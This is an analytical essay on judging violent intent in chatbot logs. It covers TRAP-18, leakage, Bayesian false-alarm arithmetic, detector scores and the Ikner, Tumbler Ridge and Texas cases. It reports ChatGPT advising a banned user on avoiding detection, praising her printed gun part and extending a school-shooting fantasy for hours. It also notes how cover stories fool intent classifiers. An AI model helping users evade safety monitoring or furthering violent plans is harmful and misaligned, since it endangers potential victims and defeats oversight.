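These figures need caution because they rest on what anonymous paid workers remembered and chose to admit in one survey. A quarter of respondents failed a simple check that required them to name the same kind of victim at the beginning and the end. The definition of violence ran from spitting to homicide, yet 24 of the 257 said they had killed or tried to kill someone, which is surprisingly many for an online sample of mostly married graduates. Respondents who tick "yes" to everything would produce much the same pattern, with the behaviours clustering together and all of them being associated with violence. Almond and colleagues accept that using a single survey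 may have inflated the links.

### How well the TRAP-18 works

Meloy developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism. It adds ten slower-moving characteristics to the eight warning behaviours, among them a personal grievance, an ideology, a thwarted career and a history of mental disorder. An assessor marks each of the 18 items as present or absent, but there is no cutoff score for taking action. As a working rule, a single warning behaviour calls for active steps, such as an interview, while the slower characteristics alone usually call only for monitoring.

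Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, review the early studies of whether the 18-indicator checklist works. Two of these studies scored only terrorists: 22 people who had carried out attacks in Europe, and 111 lone actors from Europe and the United States. In the larger sample, 70 percent had at least half of the indicators. This shows that the checklist describes terrorists reasonably well, but without a comparison group it can't show that harmless people would score differently.

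Challacombe and Lucas, who worked independently of Meloy, did include a comparison group. They scored 58 American "sovereign citizens", members of a mostly far-right movement hostile to the government. Thirty had done something violent or dangerous, and the other 28 had committed only nonviolent crimes. The checklist totals classified 76 percent of the 58 correctly, compared with the 52 percent that would have been correct if all of them had been labeled violent.

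Meloy and colleagues compared 33 attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had worried about and successfully managed. The groups differed on half of the indicators. The attackers more often showed pathway behaviour, identification, energy burst and last resort, and less often made direct threats. The comparison is limited because some of the 23 might have attacked if the authorities had left them alone. Guldimann and Meloy concede that a professional who steps in will usually never know whether the person would have attacked.

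In the sample of 111, detectable pathway behaviour was present in 93 percent of the foiled plots but 72 percent of the completed attacks, which is awkward for anyone who relies on visible signs. Luck or poor intelligence may explain the difference, but perhaps the people who succeeded were better at hiding what they were doing.

More recent figures have the same limitation. Amman and colleagues report a pooled correlation of 0.62 between TRAP-18 ratings and violence, with a plausible range from 0.35 to 0.77. This association is strong, but it comes from retrospective studies, and Amman and colleagues say the field still needs studies that rate people first and then track what they do. They also mention a data set of more than 500 attackers, all of whom showed at least one warning behaviour. That data set includes information investigators found after the attacks, and it has no comparison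 group of people who didn't attack.

A checklist still seems better than intuition. Amman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which assessors who used structured tools outperformed those who relied on unaided judgement. A company reviewer could reasonably check for each of the eight behaviours, as long as nobody converts the number found into a probability.

### Can someone leak to a machine?

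Leakage is the communication to a third party of an intent to harm a target. It has saved lives in the past because the third party was a person who could report it. In 81 percent of the 37 school-shooting cases in a Secret Service study, at least one other person knew what the attacker was thinking about or planning. In a separate study of 30 adult mass murderers, 67 percent had told someone or left a message beforehand. Neither study had a comparison group, so neither shows how many people say similar things and do nothing.

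A private chat arguably counts as leakage. Meloy and O'Toole include diaries and journals as forms of it, and one of their examples is Sirhan Sirhan, who wrote in his diary for months that Robert Kennedy must die. They limit the term to material that others could discover before the attack, whether or not the person wanted it found. A chat that a company scans fits that description better than a diary in a drawer. The Florida woman who used Claude as a diary is an example, since Anthropic's staff read her messages within hours. In WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*, Jack Campbell, the state attorney prosecuting the Florida State University case, also likens going through someone's chats to looking through a diary.

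One argument against treating statements to a chatbot as leakage is that the user may not mean to tell anyone. A person who tells his sister that he might shoot up his school has made his thoughts known to someone, perhaps because he wants her to stop him, admire him or be afraid, whereas a person who types the same words to a chatbot may believe that nobody will ever read them. Rumpf and colleagues use a wider term, "leaking", which also covers planning and an interest in earlier attacks, but they require that third parties who might disapprove could observe it in time to intervene. A chatbot that plays along doesn't meet that requirement, and if the model runs on the user's own computer, there may be nobody else to observe the conversation.

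Under both definitions, a message is leakage only if a person could find it in time, so a chat counts when the company's staff could see it. A reviewer still can't apply the 81 percent figure to chats, because it comes from what people told other people. Someone who feels unobserved may reveal a real plan he would hide from his family, or indulge a fantasy he would be ashamed to say aloud. Private chats may well contain both more true statements of intent and more false alarms than conversations with friends do.

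A question can also be serious evidence without being leakage. Someone planning an attack may ask when a building is busiest without stating any intent. That question is pathway behaviour, and a filter that searches only for declarations of intent will miss it.

### Fiction, role-play, curiosity and venting

A novelist usually wants things from a chatbot that an attacker doesn't need, such as dialogue, a motive and what happens to the survivors. She can also change the street or the weapon to suit the plot. A reviewer should become more concerned when the user drops the characters but keeps working on the logistics, or corrects the story to match a real building. But some thriller writers set their books in their home town and care a lot about accuracy, and a planner can present his questions as research for a novel. The reviewer can look for other traces of the book, such as earlier chapters,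 though many people write very little of the stories they start.

In role-play, where the user and the model speak as characters, a fantastic setting is weak evidence of whether the user intends to act. Jaswant Singh Chail's fantasy of an angel and a Sith Lord also involved the real Queen and a real crossbow. Jonathan Gavalas drove to a real address in pursuit of a robot that did not exist. It is more useful to ask which details would remain if the story stopped, such as a person the user knows, an object he owns, or a date. Even these can mislead, because people put their bosses and former partners into revenge fantasies that they have no wish to live out.

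People who are only curious tend to ask about a range of things, nearly all of them in the past. Someone who has just watched a documentary about a school attack may ask why the killers did it, what the police got wrong and what happened at another school. A planner's questions tend to narrow to one place and a future time. Exceptions are common. A student may ask about an attack on her own campus because she is frightened of one, and a planner may have spent months reading about past attacks. When a massacre is in the news, thousands of people will ask chatbots the same morbid questions on the same day.

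A user who is venting is mostly expressing a feeling. The user says what a supervisor did, swears, perhaps wishes him dead, and then cools down or changes the subject, without needing to know when the supervisor works. People who hear such remarks are usually right to let them pass, but not always. After a school shooting in Finland in 2007, Matti Saari told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his own school and start shooting, and she thought he was joking. The following September, he killed ten people at his college. Police had interviewed him the day before the shooting about videos of him firing a gun at a range, but they let him keep the gun because he held a valid licence and had broken no law.

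A calm tone is no more reassuring than an angry one. A person who has decided to act may write short, practical messages with no hostility, just as people do when they ask for help with a tax form. The best evidence of a user's intent is usually outside the log, so a reviewer who has only the log should expect to remain unsure about many users.

### Phoenix Ikner's messages

The longest published record on which to try these tools is Phoenix Ikner's. Prosecutors accuse him of killing two people and wounding several others on 17 April 2025 at Florida State University, where he was a student. He has pleaded not guilty. WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* reports that his lawyers are still working through questions about his mental state and that the trial should begin on 8 June 2027.

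WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that prosecutors released more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, dating from March 2024 onwards. Mother Jones, whose reporter read all of Ikner's prompts, counts more than 6,600 exchanges in the last twelve months. Most had nothing to do with violence. He asked almost daily about homework, clothes, haircuts, losing weight and how to talk to women.

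The table shows where the main episodes fall on Calhoun and Weston's path and how a reader at the time could have interpreted each one.

| When | What Ikner wrote | Place on the path | Other readings at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a year before | Asked whether the Oklahoma City bomber was right; said that political violence was justified | Ideation | A student trying out an extreme opinion |
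| Throughout the year | Loneliness, rejection, shame about his looks, thoughts of suicide | Grievance | An unhappy young man who needs help |
| Three months before | Called himself an "incel" (involuntarily celibate) and asked what the point of living was | Grievance | The same |
| One month before | Imagined causing a deadly vehicle crash; asked whether he would survive and whether it would count as terrorism; asked about death tolls in past massacres | Ideation, perhaps early research | Suicidal fantasy; morbid curiosity |
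| Night before | Asked whether suicide was a sin; said that everyone would be better off if he died | Grievance, with desperation | A suicidal crisis with no danger to others |
| That morning | Asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university and how many victims draw national coverage | Research and planning | Fear or curiosity after a school shooting in the news |
| That morning | Uploaded pictures of ammunition and a pistol; asked how his guns worked | Preparation | A new gun owner being careful |
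| Late that morning | Asked when the student union was busiest | Planning | Someone hoping to avoid the queue |
| Minutes before | Asked a last question about operating his shotgun | Preparation | A new gun owner again |

Ikner's chats fit the path, but the stages are unevenly spaced in time. Grievance and ideation take up almost the whole year, and nearly all of the clear planning and preparation falls within about three hours. Ikner may have prepared earlier without telling ChatGPT, so the log shows only when each stage appeared in the chat. The breach stage hardly applies, since a student can walk into a student union.

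Several warning behaviours also appear in his messages. He returned to the Oklahoma City bomber at least three times and expressed sympathy for fascists, which may be identification. His questions about suicide and God on the last night suggest last resort behaviour. By Mother Jones's count, he asked eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings on the final morning, which looks like an energy burst. As reported, he asked about an attack in those messages without announcing one, so on the narrow definition even they are closer to pathway behaviour than to leakage.

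Some of this would have concerned a trained reader who did not know the outcome. The conversation a month beforehand combined a wish to die, the killing of strangers and an interest in the death tolls of massacres. Ikner also had access to the kind of vehicle he was imagining, and at some point he asked ChatGPT about stealing it. Under the TRAP-18 working rule, a case like that deserves at least an interview. But the evidence did not point to the university or to a shooting. Ikner was a suicide risk, and someone who spoke to him in March would most likely have treated him as one.

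The evidence from the final morning is clearer. At about 9.28, roughly two and a half hours before the attack began at about 11.57, he named his own university in a question about three or more victims. The questions about guns and the busiest time at the union came in the same period, and together they gave a means, a place and a time. After one exchange about ammunition, ChatGPT invited him to say more about "what you're planning on using it for". This was close to the right question, but ChatGPT was offering to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition. OpenAI has not said whether its automated system ever flagged the account, but says it identified the account after learning of the shooting.

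OpenAI's spokesman defended the replies as factual answers with information that anyone could find in public sources, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). That description is fair for many of the individual replies, so judging them one by one misses the danger, which was that the same person asked all of those questions about one place in one morning.

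Other signs look damning mainly because we know what happened. Ikner asked what would have followed if Germany had won the Second World War, a question that several popular novels also explore. His question about the student union would have meant nothing on an ordinary Thursday. Even the account of a slow build-up over the year depends a good deal on which exchanges are selected. The 19 questions he asked on the last morning were about 3 in every 1,000 of his exchanges that year, and the Mother Jones reporter who described the archive as "a ticking time bomb" already knew about the attack.

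Researchers could measure how much of this is hindsight. They would mix Ikner's messages from before the final day with the chats of users who were just as lonely, suicidal and interested in massacres but harmed nobody. They would then ask experienced threat assessors who had not been told about the case which users they would want to interview. If the assessors chose Ikner no more often than the others, the warnings in his earlier messages were mostly apparent only in hindsight.

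## How far a flagged conversation changes the odds

Comparing Phoenix Ikner's messages with those of harmless users would help show how strong the warning signs in his messages were. But even a strong sign will mostly flag harmless people if attackers are rare enough. Bayes' rule combines the strength of a sign with the rarity of attackers.

The rule is simplest when stated in odds. Suppose a group contains 10 people who are about to attack and 1,000 who are not, so the odds for a random member are 10 to 1,000, or 1 to 100. Suppose also that 80 percent of the attackers and 10 percent of the others ask a chatbot when a certain building is busiest. That makes 8 attackers and 100 others, so the odds for someone who asks are 8 to 100. The question has multiplied the odds by eight, which is 80 percent divided by 10 percent. In general:

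odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(sign | about to attack) / P(sign | not about to attack)

Before any sign appears, the odds that someone is an attacker come from the base rate. A sign that every attacker shows doesn't change those odds if everyone else shows it too, because its likelihood ratio is 1.

### A detector for a billion users

In this invented example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and 120 of them (1 in 10 million) are about to attack somebody. An automated detector scans every conversation. It correctly flags 95 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other users, which comes to 114 attackers and about 1.2 million other people.

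Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations, and their review has a likelihood ratio of 100. They might refer 90 percent of the attackers and 0.9 percent of the others to investigators. The investigators look for physical preparation, such as a recent weapon purchase, and this check has a likelihood ratio of 50. They might find such preparation for half of the attackers referred to them and 1 percent of the others.

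| Stage | Likelihood ratio | About to attack | Not about to attack | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 to 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 114 | 1.2 million | 1 to 10,500 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 100 | 103 | 10,800 | 1 to 105 |
| Preparation found | 50 | 51 | 108 | 1 to 2.1 |

Even with this excellent detector, more than 99.9 percent of flags are wrong. After the human review, the chance that a user is about to attack is still just under 1 percent. It rises to about 32 percent only with the evidence of preparation.

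The last row of the table leaves out 69 of the 120 attackers, most of them because nobody found any preparation, and the likelihood ratios don't reflect these omissions. An investigator who looked for earlier visits to the target would have missed the synagogue attacker Robert Bowers.

The invented base rate is plausible for some kinds of violence and wrong for others. The U.S. Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks in the United States from 2016 to 2020, each of which killed or injured at least three people. With a population of about 330 million, that is one attack a year for every 9.5 million people. But "about to attack" suggests days, and the rate for any given week is closer to 1 in 500 million. Attacks on partners and attacks with fewer victims are much more common, so a detector that also covered those would have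 a higher base rate.

The likelihood ratios of 100 and 50 are probably too high. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) estimates that the tools American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial have likelihood ratios of only about 2 to 6. One of these tools, COMPAS, labelled as high risk 39.6 percent of those who reoffended violently and 9.2 percent of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. If the review and the evidence of preparation each had a ratio of 6, the final odds in the example would be about 1 to 290.

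Those tools rely mainly on criminal records, and a reviewer who reads that someone plans to attack tomorrow has better evidence than a record. But the reviewer also has a harder comparison to make than a detector, because nearly everyone the reviewer sees has talked about violence. A detector can reach a high ratio fairly easily because most users never discuss hurting anyone. The survey of people who had made threats is closer to the reviewer's position, and in that survey even pathway behaviour and leakage had ratios of only about 4.

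A company might rescale its detector's scores so that a score of 10 percent means a 10 percent chance that the user is an attacker. Pollanen proves that if the rescaling keeps users in the same order, the likelihood ratio at each cut-off stays the same. The scores become more accurate as probabilities, but they separate attackers from other people no better than before.

### Detail that costs its author nothing

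Threat assessors have traditionally treated detailed threats as more serious. Texas State University Police's *FBI Classification of Threat Risk Levels* rates a threat as medium rather than low partly because its wording suggests that the writer has thought about how to carry it out. This made sense when writers had to work out the plan themselves, because that takes hours, and someone who means to use a plan has more reason to put in the time than someone who is daydreaming.

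Working out a detailed harmful plan without a language model is what economists call a costly signal, an idea they trace to Michael Spence's 1973 work. Such a signal is informative when sending it is worth the effort only to people who have the quality it is meant to show. Language models remove most of that effort, so a person who is fantasising can now get a step-by-step plan by typing a sentence.

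In an invented example, half of the people who intended an attack and wrote about it before chatbots produced a detailed plan, compared with 2 percent of those who were fantasising. The likelihood ratio of a detailed plan was therefore 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. With a chatbot, 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second end up with one, so the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. If the odds that a writer intended an attack were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, a detailed plan used to raise them to 1 to 40 and now raises them only to 1 to 500. A plan is now much weaker evidence that its writer is an attacker, even though more attackers have one.

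Nobody has measured those four percentages, but economists have measured a similar change in job applications. On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that, before language models spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job, but afterwards tailoring no longer predicted completion.

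In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers more than 5 million proposals from the months before and after. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 percent, and it fell even for proposals written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell them apart. The correlation with a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and is harder to fake, rose by 22 percent.

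The size of the fall may not be the same for violent plans, because job applicants are trying to impress a reader and most chatbot users are not. A reviewer can also use the log to see which words the model wrote, discount those and keep the rest. The employers had no such log, and neither does a police officer who finds a typed plan in a bedroom.

Before chatbots, detail had already started to lose its value as evidence in some settings. Education Week (2024) reports that if an anonymous caller threatening a school names the exact type of rifle he is carrying, that may be a sign of a hoax, because callers can pick up such details from video games.

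The U.S. Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center found that few of the attackers who had threatened their eventual targets had said where or when they would strike, and it advises against waiting for a threat that specific. A reviewer who discounts detail supplied by the model should therefore not treat a lack of detail as reassuring.

### Facts the model cannot supply

Some details still count as evidence because they had to come from the user, like the supervisor's Friday shifts in the warehouse conversation. Similarly, according to Education Week, police and schools may respond more strongly to an anonymous threat when the caller includes something personal, such as that his mother works at the school.

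Matthew Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT contained such facts. He was the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, killing himself and injuring seven people. Five days earlier, he had asked about explosive material and where he could get it on his route from Colorado to Nevada, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*. A model could have written about explosives for anyone, but it would not have known that he was about to drive to Nevada unless he told it.

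A user's weapons are evidence of means, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many harmless people own such weapons. A likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of harmless people who show the sign. If a third of adults in a country own a gun, owning one can at most triple the odds. Far fewer people have bought a gun in the past week, so a purchase that recent can raise the odds much more.

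A private person's full name ties a plan to somebody the user could actually hurt much more than a president's name does, since everyone knows the president's name. Photographs of a weapon or a building are harder to produce than a sentence about one, but a user can download them, so a reviewer should check whether they appear elsewhere online.

Dates are most useful when they match something in the user's life, such as a court hearing or the end of a lease. The Secret Service centre found that 18 attackers in its study had put their affairs in order beforehand, such as by giving away possessions or, in one case, cancelling a cable subscription. A user might mention preparations like these to a chatbot in a conversation that doesn't involve violence.

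Repeatedly returning to one target may be the hardest of these signs for a model to create. A model can add to a fantasy within a conversation, but the user normally has to start the next conversation and bring up the same person again. Memory features weaken this sign because the model may mention that person first, so the reviewer needs to check who did so each time.

### Requests, overlapping signs and lies

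The strongest objection to discounting a model's detail is that the user asked for it. Most people who are angry with a supervisor never ask anyone for a plan, so the request is itself evidence. Spending an evening asking how to get past one particular door is stronger evidence than typing "go on", because it takes more effort. The reviewer can allow for this objection by judging the requests and setting the answers aside.

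Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the newspaper that a genuine threat is in some ways easier to recognise in a chat than in a search query, because a chat contains much more information. But he said false alarms come from people writing fiction, people indulging fantasies and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot responds. Researchers may press for detail harder than anyone, so nobody knows the likelihood ratio for a persistent request.

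Overlap between signs is a more technical difficulty. Multiplying two likelihood ratios is correct only if the second comes from people who already show the first:

ratio for both signs = ratio for the first × ratio for the second among people who show the first

Suppose that asking when a building is busiest and asking about its exits each have a ratio of 10. If everyone who asks one question also asks the other, the combined ratio is still 10, not 100. In the survey of people who had made threats, leakage overlapped with other signs in a similar way.

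Overlap could also be a problem in the invented example, because the reviewers read the same messages as the detector. If both react to the same frightening sentence, the review adds little evidence and its likelihood ratio could be close to 1. A shop's record of a gun sale is better evidence than the user's claim in the chat to have bought a gun, because the record comes from outside the chat.

Long logs create a further risk of chance matches. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) illustrates this with a system that watches for 1,000 suspicious attributes. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one, and about a 3 in 10³⁵ chance of matching 15 chosen in advance. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people. Searching a year of someone's chats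 for anything on a long list of warning signs creates a similar problem.

Pollanen's 2026 paper gives an example of two groups that are equally likely to reoffend, but the police watch one more closely, so its harmless members have more recorded risk factors. The same tool has a ratio of 56.7 in the less watched group and 4.2 in the other. Heavy chatbot users may resemble the closely watched group, since someone who has sent 13,000 messages has had many more chances to write something alarming than someone who has sent 20.

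Finally, a planner can lie and say that he is writing a novel, and a lonely teenager can falsely claim to own a rifle. A claim about the real world therefore deserves less weight until somebody checks it. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the newspaper that judging a threat means researching where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he appears to have the means. If companies published the facts they look for, some planners would stop mentioning them and some hoaxers would start, and the ratios would fall.

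### How well machines judge intent

OpenAI had 800 million weekly users when it described its monitoring system to a newspaper. People can't read that many users' chats, so software has to do the first sorting. An automated monitor assesses users' activity and alerts investigators when someone's behavior seems to be getting more frightening.

The most direct comparison with professional threat assessors is a 2025 study by Acklin, Topping and colleagues, in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*. They gave ChatGPT-4o a short guide to the TRAP-18 checklist and asked it to score one real, anonymised case. The model took less than two minutes, while two trained people took three hours and two and a half hours to score the same case.

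Acklin and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model and both people gave identical answers on the eight warning behaviours. On the ten slower-moving characteristics, kappa was 0.58 between the two people and ranged from 0.23 to 0.62 between the model and either person.

The perfect result looks less impressive after the reruns. Acklin and colleagues gave the model the same material five more times, and the kappa among those runs was 0.69 for the warning behaviours and 0.67 for the other characteristics. Only two of the five runs matched the human coders on all eight behaviours; the other three each differed on one. The researchers meant to run the model at a temperature of zero, which minimises randomness, but they seem to have typed this into the prompt, which would not have changed the setting.

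The study shows that a model can apply a checklist to one case summary about as well as trained people can. It did not test whether the scores predict violence. The summary was 2,850 words long, far shorter and better organised than a year of chats. Both human coders co-wrote the study, as did Meloy, who owns TRAP-18 and earns income from it.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) worked on something closer to a company's detector. They chose 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier to label as safe or harmful. Annotators wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve, then labelled the prompt. The researchers trained models to state the user's intent before labelling the prompt.

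The models were scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the model flags. The best model trained with a reward for stating the intent correctly averaged 0.836 over five public tests, against 0.815 for OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4. The same training without that reward reached 0.818, so the statements of intent seem to help, but only a little.

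Cover stories remained a problem. One of the simpler trained models made 205 errors on a test with many disguised requests, and in 69 percent of them it labeled a harmful prompt safe. It had often described the user's intent as the cover story presented it. Better training methods corrected many of these errors, but about 30 percent of that model's errors across three sets of prompts remained under every method.

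"Intent" in this work means what a user appears to want from a prompt, not a commitment to hurt someone. A curious student and someone planning harm could send identical prompts and would get the same label. The annotators judged from the prompt alone, and their kappa on whether a prompt was harmful was only 0.55, so the models learned from labels that annotators often disagreed on. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts, so their scores don't cover longer conversations like the one about the warehouse.

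An F1 score is also a poor guide to false alarms among ordinary users. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well models spot employees who threaten their own company, two models had the same F1 of 0.80. DeepSeek v3.2 had a false-positive rate of 0.021 on ordinary activity and escalated 3 people, while Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 0.813 and escalated 41.

The F1 score also depends heavily on the share of harmful cases in the test. The hypothetical detector that catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attackers and other users, but only about 0.0002 among the 1.2 billion users.

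## Deciding whether to ban, warn or call the police

After software flags a conversation, people at the AI company have to decide what to do about the user. They can take no action, close the account, alert a parent or call the police.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI described its procedure in April 2026, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

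1. Software looks for signs of danger in what users write and do. The tools range from simple blocklists to reasoning models.
2. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or ask for a more detailed review.
3. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account. It also tries to close the user's other accounts and to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
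4. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, staff investigate further and rate the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

The post leaves out the criteria for rating risk and the number of cases that get that far.

Reviewers ban users for breaking OpenAI's rules, but the decision to report them to the police depends on whether they may hurt somebody. A horror writer who keeps pushing the model for gore might break the rules without endangering anyone. OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence. A ban therefore alerts the user that the company has noticed him without alerting his family or the police, and he can switch to another chatbot.

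OpenAI has been adding responses that stop short of calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might suspend the account if this keeps happening. *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (Reuters, 2026) reports that developers in New Zealand are working on a tool that would direct ChatGPT users with violent extremist tendencies to support from people and chatbots.

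OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That makes sense for users who endanger only themselves, but a reviewer can't always tell whether someone also endangers others. Phoenix Ikner's messages in the year before the Florida State University shooting pointed mainly to suicide, so a reviewer following that rule might well not have referred his case to the police until the morning of the shooting.

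Anthropic seems to follow a similar sequence, judging by the case of the Florida woman who used Claude as a diary. One arrest isn't enough to show how much evidence Anthropic requires before calling the police, or how often it decides not to call. After Jonathan Gavalas's family sued, Google said that Gemini's safeguards generally perform well, but that statement doesn't explain when its staff would report a user.

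Some conversations may never reach a reviewer. Businesses buy ChatGPT on terms that largely keep OpenAI from looking at what their employees write, and Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use it on such plans. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told the magazine that in practice the company probably can't see into them. A threat assessor who had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces, and that they came to light only because investigators were already looking at the person for other reasons.

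### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI made its most criticised decision in June 2025, after its software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing gun violence for several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management closed the account but decided against alerting the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government the following February that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

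Families of the victims are suing OpenAI and claim that its internal assessments described a "credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that plaintiffs also allege that the safety team recommended a police referral and that leaders vetoed it. OpenAI denies that its decision-makers neglected safety. The two descriptions of the June messages can both be accurate, because a threat can be credible and specific without being imminent.

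Van Rootselaar soon logged on with a second account and told ChatGPT about the ban, describing some of what the reviewers had read. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), she said she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, and claimed that the scenario had not been real. ChatGPT told her why the company would have flagged it and advised her on how to avoid being caught again.

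The table shows what happened when, and who was in a position to notice.

| When | What Van Rootselaar did | Who could have known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Started a fire at home | Local police, who came to the house |
| June 2025 | Described herself attacking a real mall | OpenAI's reviewers |
| August 2025 | Asked for a scenario in which she attacked a college | OpenAI, had it found the second account |
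| September 2025 | Asked about testing a gun; sent a photograph of a gun part she had made on a 3D printer | The same |
| Last six months | Allegedly talked daily with an American, James Cody Bryant, about weapons and targets | Bryant |
| December 2025 | Asked for advice on making another gun part | OpenAI, had it found the second account |
| 10 February 2026 | Asked about the timing of past school shootings, then killed eight people | The same, perhaps too late |

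In June the reviewers had a violent scenario with a real target, but they did not have the police's records, and the gun parts came later. The stronger evidence built up in the second account, where photographs and practical questions about real weapons were mixed with invented stories of massacres. The killer in one story was called "Jess". Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar had printed the same name on the gun part, which ChatGPT called "super cute".

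The stories alone would have been hard to judge. She had recently lost an account for describing herself shooting people in a mall, so she had good reason to present everything as fiction, whether or not she meant any of it. The gun part looks more like preparation. A hobbyist might make the same part, but the lost account makes that explanation less likely.

The failure to find the second account may therefore have mattered more than the decision in June. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company has not explained how that system missed her for eight months.

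A call in June might not have prevented the attack either. The police already knew of Van Rootselaar, who had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary stays in hospital. They had once taken guns from her home. Those guns were later returned, but she used different ones in the attack. A report about the mall might have made the police look at her again, or they might have filed it without acting.

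There is also reason to be cautious about the published logs. The Mother Jones reporter relied on anonymous sources and on chat material he reviewed himself, and Global News points out that the September article does not describe its sources. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. The account of the daily conversations with Bryant comes from a criminal complaint, and Bryant has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy to commit murder.

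### A rule without target, means and timing

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might report a user if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By February 2026, it needed less evidence to make a report. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria allowed for users who may be about to commit an attack but never discuss its target, means and timing. She added that under these criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

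There are good reasons for the change, including the Secret Service centre's advice not to wait for a threat that specific. The old approach also favoured anyone careful enough to leave out a detail.

OpenAI's reporting standard still uses the word "imminent", which fits the June account badly. The attack came eight months later, at a house and a school instead of a mall. If OpenAI would report that account today, its reviewers must be treating danger without a date as if it could come soon. That may be the right policy, but it covers many more people than the wording suggests.

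O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before her letter. The change therefore seems to have begun before the shooting. If so, the company could have rechecked recently banned accounts against the new standard. Either nobody rechecked the June account, or the account did not meet the new standard either, which would contradict her assurance.

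### A teenager in Texas and a stalker in Florida

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff met to review about ten cases and decide when to call the police. Mint, an Indian newspaper summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes two of the users, both teenagers.

In one case, a boy in Texas came home from school and asked ChatGPT to help him fantasise about shooting his teachers and classmates. He gave it pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school and photographs of students he imagined killing. The model continued the fantasy for hours, including how the attack would go. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and employees know of no violence by him since.

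The other was a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. OpenAI did report that student, but Mint does not say what the police found.

The Texas boy supplied facts that no model could have invented, including the layout of his school and, apparently, a gun. Judging from the written evidence, he looks at least as dangerous as Van Rootselaar did in June. As far as OpenAI knows, he has hurt nobody, while she killed eight people. The company made the same decision about both of them, so neither outcome can show whether its threshold was right. His record so far also doesn't prove that he is harmless. A threat assessor would have wanted to know whether the gun was real and whether he could get it, and OpenAI's staff couldn't find out.

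Reports about Darren Zhou cover more of the case, from his chats to his sentence. Zhou was a 25-year-old financial analyst whose girlfriend left him in March 2026. Over about two months, he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill her. According to ABC Color's *Condenan a un hombre en Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026), OpenAI warned in an emergency notice that he had described a plan for a murder-suicide and was tracking her schedule. He also told the chatbot that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun.

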